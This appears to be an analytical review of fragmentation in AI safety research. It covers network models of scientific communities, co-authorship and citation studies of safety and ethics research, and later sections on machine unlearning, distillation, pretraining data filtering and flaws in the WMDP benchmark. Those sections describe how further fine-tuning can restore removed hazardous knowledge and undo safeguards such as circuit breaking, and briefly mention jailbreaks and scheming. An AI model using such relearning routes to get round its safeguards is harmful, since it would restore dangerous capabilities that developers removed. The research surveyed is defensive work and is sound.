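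A small calculation shows why, using invented numbers and a cruder rule than Zollman's. Suppose the new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Two laboratories each try the new method ten times, and a laboratory drops the method if it works in fewer than half of the trials the laboratory knows about. If they pool their 20 results, there is a 13% chance that both drop it. If each sees only its own results, each has a 17% chance of dropping it, but the chance that both do is only about 3%. As long as one laboratory carries on, it can collect enough evidence to persuade the other to return to the new method.

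However, isolated laboratories can lose time on the worse method. There is a 28% chance that exactly one of them goes back to it, where it will stay until it hears from the other, so the groups have to talk eventually. Zollman found that a community can also preserve variety if its members start with strong opinions, but strong opinions and sparse connections together can keep it divided for too long.

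Later work narrowed the result considerably. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that sparse connections helped mainly when learning was hard because there were few scientists, each collected little data, or the two methods were almost equally good. If the two laboratories each ran 100 trials instead of ten and pooled their results, they would wrongly drop the new method only about 0.2% of the time, so isolating them could help very little. Frey and Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed how the scientists interact and assess theories, and found that the effect of connections depended heavily on such details.

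Zollman's model and the simulation by Balietti and colleagues also make opposite assumptions about evidence. In the simulation, every scientist is always drawn toward the truth, whatever they currently believe, whereas in Zollman's model, no new evidence for an idea appears once people abandon it. Parts of AI safety are probably closer to Zollman's model, since the field is small and an approach that nobody works on produces no results.

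Even so, his argument gives limited support to subfield lists. His isolated scientists all work on the same question, so if one group is wrong, the others may still be right. A list usually separates people who work on different questions. Cutting unlearning researchers off from interpretability researchers doesn't give anyone a second attempt at either problem. Separation could help two groups that were trying different ways to make models forget, if each would otherwise have given up too early after hearing about the other's failures.

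A field can also use a variety of methods without splitting into groups that don't talk to each other. Reis and La Cava want researchers to check a model with different methods from those they used to align it. They imagine a cleaner who switches on the ceiling light, which sends most of the insects under the sofas, and then removes the few still in view. An inspector who uses the same light will think the room is clean. The inspector needs a torch, but can still talk to the cleaner.

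### Would a common vocabulary help?

If terminology is part of the problem, agreeing on shared terms seems like an inexpensive remedy. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective projects in AI security, but not among the ten most important. They noted that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of advanced AI on national security. They thought that without shared terms, funders and researchers could miss chances to work together.

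The ranking combined three kinds of information. After five interviews, the researchers drew up 60 possible projects, and 14 experts at a workshop suggested more and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers then searched for existing work on each. The formula was

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1)).

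A project with one existing competitor therefore scores half as much as an otherwise identical project with none.

Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted them to a much more uneven scale, on which a 5 was worth ten times as much as a 4. They published an average of 15.20 for the taxonomy, along with two measures of how much the experts disagreed. Only one set of ratings fits all three figures:

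| Rating | Points | Experts who gave it | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

One expert gave 100 of the 152 points. If that person had given 4, the average would have fallen to 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness score from 0.51 to about 0.21, well below the next project's 0.48. (The taxonomy came tenth by raw score but is ninth in the published table, which leaves out a project that was already among the most important.) Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small panels and the uneven scale make the results sensitive to individual judgments. The ranking is a reasonable sign that some experts see a problem with terminology, but it is little evidence of whether a taxonomy would bring subfields together.

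Gekker and colleagues suggest a living glossary that can record several meanings of a term. They warn that standardising too early could suppress useful differences in how people think. They also write that some disputes about words reflect real disagreements that definitions won't remove.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński had made that case at length a month earlier in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). They distinguish three things that people mean by an aligned system: one that reliably does what its developers want, one that doesn't make society worse, or one that won't pursue goals of its own against human interests. These aims can conflict. For example, making a language model invent fewer facts improves its reliability and may reduce misinformation, but someone who fears an AI takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and so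 more dangerous if its goals are bad.

This example shows that the aims could conflict, but not how often they do. Jha and colleagues do not settle how much such fixes increase the abilities a model would need for scheming, and they accept that some work, such as filtering training data, could serve the last two aims with little harm to the first. But if they are right about even a few cases, a single definition of alignment would appear to settle a disagreement while people still wanted different things. A glossary is more useful when the disagreement is only about words, as when three groups have different names for similar methods.

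Jha and colleagues want authors to state which kind of alignment they mean, and conferences to have separate submission tracks and reviewers for each kind. They rely partly on a citation study, which found that researchers on AI ethics and on AI safety mostly cite their own side, but they consider its proposals for uniting the two literatures premature. Separate reviewers would judge papers by standards that suit them, but would also strengthen the mechanism that kept the two interpretability groups apart. A conference could reduce the damage by assigning a reviewer from each area to papers that fall between two areas.

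Many NLP researchers began calling their interpretability work "mechanistic" when students and grant money were flowing to work under that name. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that the shared term had not fully united them with the newer mechanistic interpretability group, and that the two groups still favoured different conferences. They thought inviting NLP researchers to speak at the newer group's meetings was more promising. Saphra has since written *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) with Fazl Barez, an organiser of a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and more than 20 other researchers.

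## How can fragmentation be measured, and what has been found?

A joint paper such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* is one sign that two groups are in contact. Researchers measure fragmentation across a whole field by looking at who writes papers with whom, whose papers cite whose, and how far topics overlap. Three recent studies used such measures to examine AI safety and AI ethics, or the main branches of AI. None tested the effect of a problem list, but they show what these measures can and can't detect.

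### Why homophily needs a baseline

Homophily is the share of collaborations that are between members of the same group. The raw figure is hard to interpret because some collaborations would stay within a group even if researchers chose co-authors at random. If 60% of a field's researchers worked on safety and 40% on ethics, random choice would pair two safety researchers 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and two ethics researchers 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so 52% of collaborations would stay within a group.

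If the observed figure is 83%, it exceeds chance by 31 points out of a possible 48:

(0.83 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.65

On this scale, 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. In a field split 90 to 10, the same 83% would show almost no separation beyond chance, because random choice would already keep 82% of collaborations within a group. The corrected figure would be about 0.06.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

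In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the venues cover machine learning or NLP in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They kept the 6,442 papers that matched at least one of 216 hand-picked keywords and that a language model judged to be mainly about safety or ethics.

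They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, and scored each author the same way across all their papers. About 45% of papers were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics and 9.5% mixed. For the co-author network, they kept only the 4,564 people with more than one paper.

Homophily in this network was 83.1%. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two kinds of random network. One kept the collaborations but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors, and the other rewired the collaborations but kept the number each author had. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either kind, though the text gives no figures for the random networks.

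The missing baseline can be calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent only if about 47% of collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers and 17% crossed over. With those proportions, random mixing would put about 51% of collaborations within the same field, so the corrected homophily is about 0.66. Roytburg and Miller also built a network linking papers that share an author. Its raw homophily was 71.2%, which the same correction reduces to about 0.40. The papers are less divided than the researchers because someone who writes one paper on each side links the two papers directly.

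The labels make the result for people less clear than it looks. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field, yet 51% of the authors in the network had mixed profiles. And a purely safety author can't have written a paper with a purely ethics author, because that paper would have to be purely about both. The 17% of collaborations that crossed over must therefore involve mixed authors, and the calculation seems to have put each of them on one side or the other. So the headline figure describes people who lean towards a field, many of whom have published on both. (The 51% may itself be too high. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so one paper that uses both words is enough to make an author mixed.)

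The labels also depend on the collaborations they are used to explain. Suppose an ethics researcher with one earlier paper writes two papers with a safety researcher on jailbreaks, which are ways to trick a model into breaking its rules. Two-thirds of the ethics researcher's papers are now about safety, so both people may count as safety researchers, and a collaboration between fields looks like one within a field. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors' labels and their joint papers. A better study would label people by what they wrote before they began writing together.

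### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. In their abstract, they similarly attribute more than 85% of the connections between the communities to 5% of papers. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and could easily break down.

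However, when they shuffled the labels, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people connect everybody. It would appear with any division of the authors into two groups. The extra concentration between safety and ethics is statistically significant but small.

The evidence for fragility is also mixed. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8%, and it reached 90.7% after they removed 400. They put more weight on the top 1%'s share of the chains, which fell to zero after 100 people were removed. The share also fell to zero in both random networks, which is unsurprising because 100 is twice the number of people in the top 1%.

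Their appendix shows how often a co-authorship chain of a given length can connect two researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, and people who only share a co-author are two steps apart.

| Maximum steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, the connection rate for mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) was only 2.4 points below the average for the two kinds of same-group pair. At seven steps, the gap was one point and no longer statistically significant. At both distances, mixed pairs were more likely to be connected than pairs of ethics researchers.

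Roytburg and Miller emphasize a different comparison, in which shuffled labels gave 21.5% at five steps against the observed 16.9%. But same-group pairs averaged 19.3%, also below 21.5%, so the divide between the fields can't explain the whole shortfall. Safety and ethics researchers seem to prefer co-authors from their own field, but that preference leaves them only slightly further apart in the wider network.

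These findings all concern co-authorship, but people can also learn from papers by strangers. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, which doesn't rule out an exchange of ideas. They also excluded preprints, partly to avoid counting papers twice when they later appeared at conferences. Most problem lists are preprints, so the network leaves out most of them, along with much of the work that responds to them.

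### Shared concerns without much discussion

Groups that rarely write together may still work on the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, this time including preprints. It found that researchers in both fields worry about systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and models that fail when conditions change. They also try to work out what people value and get models to respect it.

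Even so, few papers discussed the other field in any depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The model scored 95.4% of papers as "disengaged". Another 72 papers combined ideas from both fields without engaging with the other's positions, and 32 were hostile to the other field. Only 59 did what they called critical bridging, openly addressing disagreements while looking for work the two sides can share.

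Like homophily, the 95.4% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Someone writing about a faster training method has little reason to discuss unfair hiring software, and most papers in any field probably ignore neighboring fields. One useful comparison would be how often computer vision papers discuss the positions of NLP researchers. Papers that cited the other field only in passing also counted as disengaged. About a quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mentioned the other field at all.

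Some of the scores were hard to agree on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the homophily formula. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, but their scores were then no longer independent of the model's.

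They found that 17% of the risks and remedies discussed in disengaged ethics papers came from the list drawn up for safety, compared with 30% in hostile ethics papers and 39% in those that did critical bridging. Only 26 ethics papers were hostile, but people who attack another field still seem to pick up its subject matter. A measure that counted only friendly contact would miss this.

Whether a topic counts as shared can also depend on how people classify it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning among the methods exclusive to safety, then name it as a focus of both fields' work on data governance and privacy. Both can be true because unlearning has separate uses in safety and privacy, but a count of shared topics would depend on which use the counter had in mind.

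Problem lists mostly create divisions within safety research, which neither of these comparisons measures. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review by the same pair, comes closer to measuring them. It mapped which terms appeared together in 383 safety papers collected by late 2023 and found four clusters: people and society, safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and adversarial attacks. The map shows terms rather than researchers, who may work in several clusters, but it suggests that safety research already had several vocabularies before the unlearning and multi-agent lists came out.

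### Citations between branches of AI

Citations are a more direct sign that results travel. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They divided them into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, NLP, and the web and information retrieval. To allow for size, they divided the number of citations from one subfield to another by the number they would expect by chance:

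expected citations = (share of papers in the citing subfield) × (share of papers in the cited subfield) × (all citations)

Suppose one subfield has 30% of the papers, another has 20%, and there are 1,000 citations in total. If citations were random, we would expect 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60 from the first subfield to the second. If there are actually 90, the ratio of actual to expected citations is 1.5.

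Across the whole period, vision papers cited other vision papers at 5.3 times the expected rate. The ratio was 4.6 within NLP and 4.4 within web research. The only link between two subfields that clearly exceeded chance was from vision to machine learning, at 1.1. Machine learning papers cited each of the other subfields at no more than 0.3 times the expected rate, so specialists drew on a common core that seldom cited their work.

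Li and colleagues conclude that the subfields have become more open. Vision's ratio for citing machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 over the period, and NLP's from 0.6 to 1.1. Topics also moved closer together on the study's map of the literature, as researchers began building models that handle both text and images. But vision also became more inward-looking, with its internal ratio rising from 4.1 to 6.2. The range of outside disciplines citing each subfield, or cited by it, stayed much the same.

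The fall in general AI's internal ratio, from 2.0 to 0.4, is weaker evidence of openness than it appears. Its ratios with the other subfields were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, so by the end almost all its ratios were below chance. The formula counts papers and ignores how many citations each subfield gives or receives, so these low ratios may only mean that papers from general AI conferences gave or received fewer citations.

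None of the five subfields belongs to AI safety, so these trends can't show whether safety research is fragmenting. They show that a subfield can cite both itself and a neighbour more at the same time, which a single fragmentation score would miss. Citation habits also changed considerably over the years, so a change that follows a problem list may have other causes.

### Who wrote the three lists

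A simpler check is to compare the authors named on each list's title page. The unlearning list (Barez et al.) has 19 authors, the cooperative AI list (Dafoe et al.) has eight, and the multi-agent risk list (Hammond et al.) has 44. The unlearning list shares no authors with the other two, which have three in common: Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson.

A lack of shared authors is weak evidence of a divide. If 19 people and 44 people were drawn at random from a field of 1,000, they would have no one in common about 42% of the time. Such random draws would give groups of eight and 44 three people in common well under 1% of the time, but the two lists that share three authors cover related subjects, and all three people gave DeepMind as an affiliation both times. Hughes and Leibo are among the multi-agent paper's major contributors, while Larson is among its advisers.

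Comparing title pages also misses people who know each other from other projects. Casper, David Krueger and José Hernández-Orallo, who all co-wrote the unlearning list, had already worked together on *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a field-wide survey. Four of their coauthors on the survey, Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan, Jakob Foerster and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later co-wrote the multi-agent list. The technical governance list also connects the two groups, since Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall both worked on it before Reuel co-wrote the multi-agent list and Bucknall the unlearning list.

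Long author lists also distort counts of collaborations. A paper with four authors adds six pairs of co-authors, while the multi-agent list, with 44 authors, adds 946. Many of those pairs may never have communicated directly. Co-authorship counts used to judge whether an open-problem list brought people together should therefore exclude the list itself.

### Joint venues and shared problems

Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral events that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both groups. They consider the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI well suited to hosting these because it holds a conference for both communities. But they note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

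Their own data suggest that sharing a venue isn't enough to bring the two communities together. About 77% of the papers came from general machine learning and NLP conferences, where both communities publish, yet homophily was still 83.1%. A conference with thousands of papers is a poor test of whether a small workshop would help, though, because people can attend for days without meeting anyone from the other group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar problem at smaller events, where each community states its priorities and nobody discusses how those priorities conflict.

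Requiring mixed teams would automatically lower homophily, even if nobody learned anything. A fairer test would compare teams that a joint workshop narrowly accepted with teams it narrowly rejected, and count how often their members worked with or cited the other research community over the next few years, excluding the workshop papers. Comparing all attendees with all non-attendees would be less useful, since people who choose to attend are probably already keener to collaborate.

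Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer to start with "bridging problems", which both fields have reason to work on. They expect that joint work on them could bring the communities closer later, but they didn't test this. Their results give some reason for doubt, because people in the two fields can evidently make the same argument without answering each other. Among the 163 papers that weren't disengaged, about three-quarters from each field questioned what safety evaluations can establish. But evaluation and benchmarking came up in 67% of the papers that combined ideas without real engagement, compared with 49% of those that did critical bridging.

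Questions about whose values a model should follow also attract people from both sides, but technical problems mostly don't. About 31% of the 59 existing bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers dealt with robustness to attack, which 20% of disengaged papers covered.

The best candidates are probably problems that neither group can solve alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest studying safeguards that interfere with each other. For example, methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and one paper they cite proves that it is harder to make learning both private and robust than to achieve either property alone. They also recommend research on the collective safety of many AI systems, a theme they found in only six of the 163 papers. Kasirzadeh helped write the multi-agent list, so this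 isn't an independent endorsement. A subfield list could include such problems with little effort and identify the neighbouring group that has the missing expertise.

### How to isolate a list's effect

None of the three studies compared a subfield before and after a problem list was published. Roytburg and Miller combined six years of papers into one network, and Li and colleagues studied subfields outside AI safety in five-year blocks. The most direct way to estimate a list's effect would be to count citations between its subfield and neighbouring ones before and after publication, then do the same for a similar subfield without a list.

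In an invented example, the ratio of observed to expected citations between unlearning and interpretability falls from 0.50 to 0.40 after the unlearning list is published. Over the same period, the ratio between a comparison subfield and interpretability falls from 0.55 to 0.50. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimated effect of the list, a fall of 0.05, which is half the raw fall. This estimate assumes that both ratios would have fallen equally without the list. Researchers could check whether that is plausible by seeing whether the two ratios moved together for several years beforehand.

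The raw share of citations that stay inside a subfield would be misleading, because lists tend to appear when a subfield is growing, and growth alone raises that share. If a subfield grows from 100 of a field's 1,000 papers to 300 of its 1,200, and everyone cites at random, the share rises from 10% to 25%. The ratio corrects for this. The study would also need to include preprints and exclude citations of the list itself, which would otherwise look like new contact between subfields.

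Choosing which papers belong to the subfield is harder. A search for terms that the list introduced would miss papers that still use older terms. Researchers would do better to have readers sort papers by content, without seeing the references or the date, and to group authors by the work they did before the list came out.

A good comparison subfield would be about as fashionable as the one being studied and as close to its neighbouring subfields. One option is a subfield that got its own list later. For example, frontier risk management could serve as a comparison for 2025, because the list by Ziosi and colleagues appeared only in April 2026. However, it is less technical than unlearning, and its researchers may have read the unlearning list, which would make that list's effect look smaller. Because a single comparison is weak evidence, researchers should repeat the calculation for several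 lists and for invented publication dates, to see how often a similar change occurs when no list appeared.

Time also limits what can be measured. The unlearning and multi-agent lists are less than two years old, and many papers published in their first year must have been under way before the lists came out. The cooperative AI list has been out for nearly six years, but that period includes the language-model boom that began in late 2022, so its comparison subfield would need to be one that the boom affected about as strongly.

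## Did the unlearning list sharpen research on unlearning?

The unlearning list seems to have had a modest effect on research. At least three later papers cite it, but other researchers worked on the same problems without it. Barez and colleagues probably helped researchers distinguish two questions that are both called "unlearning", though most of the progress on their open problems seems to have started elsewhere.

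### Removing data and removing an ability

Barez and colleagues distinguish removing data from controlling a capability. When a customer asks a company to delete her records, engineers know exactly what to delete. Nobody can make a similar list for the ability to break into computer networks. That ability combines ordinary programming, knowledge of how networks work and general reasoning, all of which a model needs for legitimate work. Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning gets harder as it becomes harder to trace a model's abilities to particular training examples.

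They conclude that unlearning can be only one part of making AI safe. They call privacy its most viable use, because privacy requests concern identifiable pieces of data, but they leave it out of their study because earlier surveys had focused on it. Unlearning is an imperfect fit even for privacy, because the law treats data as either deleted or not, while engineers can offer only a probability that a model has lost it. They end by asking researchers to find cases where unlearning works for removing data, and to develop ways of controlling capabilities that don't rely on unlearning.

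The distinction wasn't new. *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, a post on a Stanford University website, had already separated requests to withdraw data from attempts to correct a model that had learned something dangerous. It suggested that companies could save up the withdrawal requests and satisfy them at the next retraining, perhaps once a year. An older LessWrong discussion, *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, distinguished facts, tendencies such as dishonesty, and abilities, such as coding, that are more than a collection of facts. Barez and colleagues added a sustained argument that unlearning is much more limited for capabilities than for data.

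### Two tests of forgetting

Suppose a model's training data included a chemist's private notes on a toxic compound, and the company says the model has unlearned them. A privacy test checks whether the model resembles one never trained on the notes, while a safety test checks whether the ability to make the compound can return, either through further training or because the model works out the method from harmless chemistry.

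A model can pass the safety test but fail the privacy test. In an invented case, a model trained on a chemist's notes reads the start of a sentence from them and gives the chemist's next word a probability of 0.60. A model that never saw the notes would give it 0.02. Unlearning lowers the first model's probability to 0.0001. If the dangerous ability is really gone, the model passes the safety test. But the probability is now 200 times lower than normal, so someone who knows the normal figure could guess that the notes were once in the training data.

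Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found the opposite failure in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" with the same design on the English alone. They adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost indistinguishable from the oracle's, so judged by its outputs, it had forgotten Korean. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened with a model that was supposed to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

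Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights. The bilingual model would have failed a stricter privacy standard called exact unlearning, which requires the weights to match those of a model retrained without the data. That is impractical for large language models, so researchers usually settle for similar outputs.

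Even the oracle might not satisfy Barez and colleagues. A model that never saw the chemist's notes passes the privacy test by definition, yet it may know enough ordinary chemistry to work out how to make the compound. The two tests therefore differ in their ideal result as well as their method. *Critique of Machine Unlearning*, a LessWrong post, raises the question of what a model should say when asked about a topic it has unlearned. Privacy researchers can answer that it should say whatever a model that never saw the data would say, but safety researchers have no equally precise answer.

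### Making forgetting last

Barez and colleagues listed resistance to relearning among their open problems, and noted that a little training on harmless, unrelated text can bring hazardous knowledge back. To make relearning harder, Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability with an existing unlearning method, then used distillation, training a network with random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The copy learned that model's behavior but mostly didn't pick up the ability still hidden in it. With each of three unlearning methods, the copies relearned more slowly than the models they copied, and some were nearly as resistant as a model retrained without the unwanted data.

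Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They changed every weight according to the formula

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

where α sets how much of the old network to erase and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.80 and a noise value of 0.50 give 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.35. They then trained the damaged network to copy the undamaged one until it had recovered most of its useful abilities. More damage made the forgetting last longer but took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing, and people had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

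Those figures come from models with about 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) and tasks chosen to be easy to separate. Lee and colleagues also tried a model with two billion parameters and a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The unwanted knowledge again came back more slowly, but scores on a general exam were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect they stopped the copying too early, after using text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. If so, a company with more computing power could do better, but this result is less impressive than the Korean one.

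### Keeping the knowledge out

An alternative to unlearning is to remove dangerous text before training. In June 2025, Lee and colleagues considered precise filtering impractical at the scale required. Two months later, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) described a filter for text on weapons-relevant biology that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filter took little compute because it examined few documents closely. More than 90% of documents passed a keyword search and needed no further check. A small language model then classified the rest, and the filter removed those labeled risky. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped this second check and discarded every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the main training set. A topic with a distinctive vocabulary is probably much easier to filter than a tendency such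 as deceiving people, which has no obvious keywords.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, then tried to teach them the biology that filtering had removed. They report that earlier safeguards fail after several hundred steps of further training, or fewer. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. They also still lacked this knowledge after training on unrelated encyclopedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

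The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues gave them 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

The weakness could be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could let only trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive knowledge. Barez and colleagues had wanted unlearning techniques to provide this kind of selective access, for example for security professionals who need details of software flaws, but filtering might provide it more simply.

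### What a score means

Barez and colleagues asked for standard benchmarks that safety researchers could rely on, but researchers already had one in common, WMDP. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering study, says that unlearning papers commonly use it. WMDP's biology section has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that someone would need before making a biological weapon.

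The shared test was unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. Their unfiltered models scored about 50%. If a model with that score guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it knows about a third of the answers (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.50). If it instead picks the longest answer, and that is right 46% of the time on those questions too, it knows only about 7% (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.46 ≈ 0.50). An unlearning method might therefore remove everything the model knew and lower the score only from 50% to 46%. A drop to 25% might come mainly from the model no longer picking the longest answer.

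To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice but slightly worse when the model rated the answers separately.

A failed experiment was another warning. The researchers trained some models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False statements shouldn't teach the right answers, so the researchers suspected the extra biology had only made the models better at guessing.

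In October 2024, three months before the list appeared, *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* argued that features common to many benchmarks can give misleading signs of progress, using attacks on particular algorithms as examples. The criticism therefore arose independently of the list, though the list may have brought it to more readers.

Side effects are another problem on the list, and they are also hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on general tests, including school and college biology. They left virology and medical genomics out of the check on harmless biology because those subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous questions. The exclusion is understandable, but a vaccine researcher would probably notice any damage in those subjects first. Barez and colleagues also worried about blind spots, since removing knowledge of a security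 flaw from a model means programmers can't use the model to detect it. General exams like those in the two studies would be unlikely to reveal such a gap.

The filtering study gives some evidence against one warning in Barez and colleagues' list, that combining safety techniques could make a model's performance progressively worse. When O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, the models resisted more kinds of attack and did about as well on the other tests. This is only one combination on fairly small models, but a list of open problems should prompt people to look for results like this.

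### How much credit the list deserves

Lee and colleagues cite the list in their introduction, as one of three references for using unlearning to remove capabilities. They cite earlier experiments for the failures that motivated their work. O'Brien and colleagues mention the list in their summary of related work. Neither paper credits the list with suggesting the study, and Barez and colleagues themselves cited five earlier papers on how easily models relearn. Researchers would very likely have worked on relearning in 2025 without the list.

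*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, February 2026) makes more use of the list. It distinguishes unlearning particular examples, mainly for privacy, from unlearning a behaviour, mainly for safety. It cites Barez and colleagues for the point that unlearning a behaviour has to reach beyond the few examples that engineers provide, and adds that this makes success hard to define or measure. The list supplied part of the paper's argument, but David Krueger, one of the paper's four authors, also helped write the list.

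The filtering study shares even more authors with the list. Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal worked on both, and Barez and colleagues thanked Xander Davies, a fourth member of the filtering team, for comments. These people knew the problems before the list came out, so their later work is weak evidence of the list's effect on readers. The study by Lee and colleagues is a better test, because it shares no authors with the list and came out of a training programme for people entering alignment. Newcomers were therefore publishing on relearning within five months of the list, although they may well have begun before reading it.

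The list could have done more to help researchers recognise a solution. Barez and colleagues name resistance to relearning as one of five things to evaluate, but don't say how much retraining a model should withstand. Lee and colleagues retrained models for up to 500 steps in their main experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues for up to 10,000, so a method could appear to work in one study and fail in the other. Without a shared threshold, researchers could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it had forgotten enough.

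### One name for several methods

Barez and colleagues may also have blurred the term they were trying to clarify. Their table of unlearning methods includes teaching a model to answer sensitive questions with "I don't know" and in-context methods, such as prompting the model to avoid certain knowledge. Both can leave the knowledge in place, so neither meets the list's requirement that the model no longer retain it.

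Later authors mostly use "unlearning" more narrowly. Lee and colleagues present it as an attempt to fix what training on human feedback leaves behind. Siddiqui and colleagues put refusal training in a separate category, as do O'Brien and colleagues, who put "unlearning" in quotation marks after their preferred term, "capability suppression". Three papers are a small sample, but their usage is closer to the list's definition than the list's table is.

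The yearly review by Arb Research divides the work differently again, with separate entries for unlearning, data filtering and reducing harm from open-weight models. The last borrows the phrase "deep ignorance". A newcomer who read only the unlearning entry would find a remark about intervening during pretraining, but could easily miss how far data filtering, the rival method, had come.

The researchers behind these entries read each other's work. Casper appears in the review's unlearning entry and was joint first author of the filtering study. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, built a hybrid of two earlier defences, and offered their models for testing unlearning algorithms. Lee and colleagues judged success against a model retrained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues apparently cite that paper as closely related, but they describe its models as having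 at most 500 million parameters, when one experiment used two billion.

Some safety papers on unlearning also draw on privacy research. Lee and colleagues explain the privacy definition and cite papers that use it. Eleni Triantafillou, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on capability control, had earlier worked on evaluating unlearning for privacy. To find out whether privacy researchers read the safety papers, someone would need to count citations in privacy journals and conferences.

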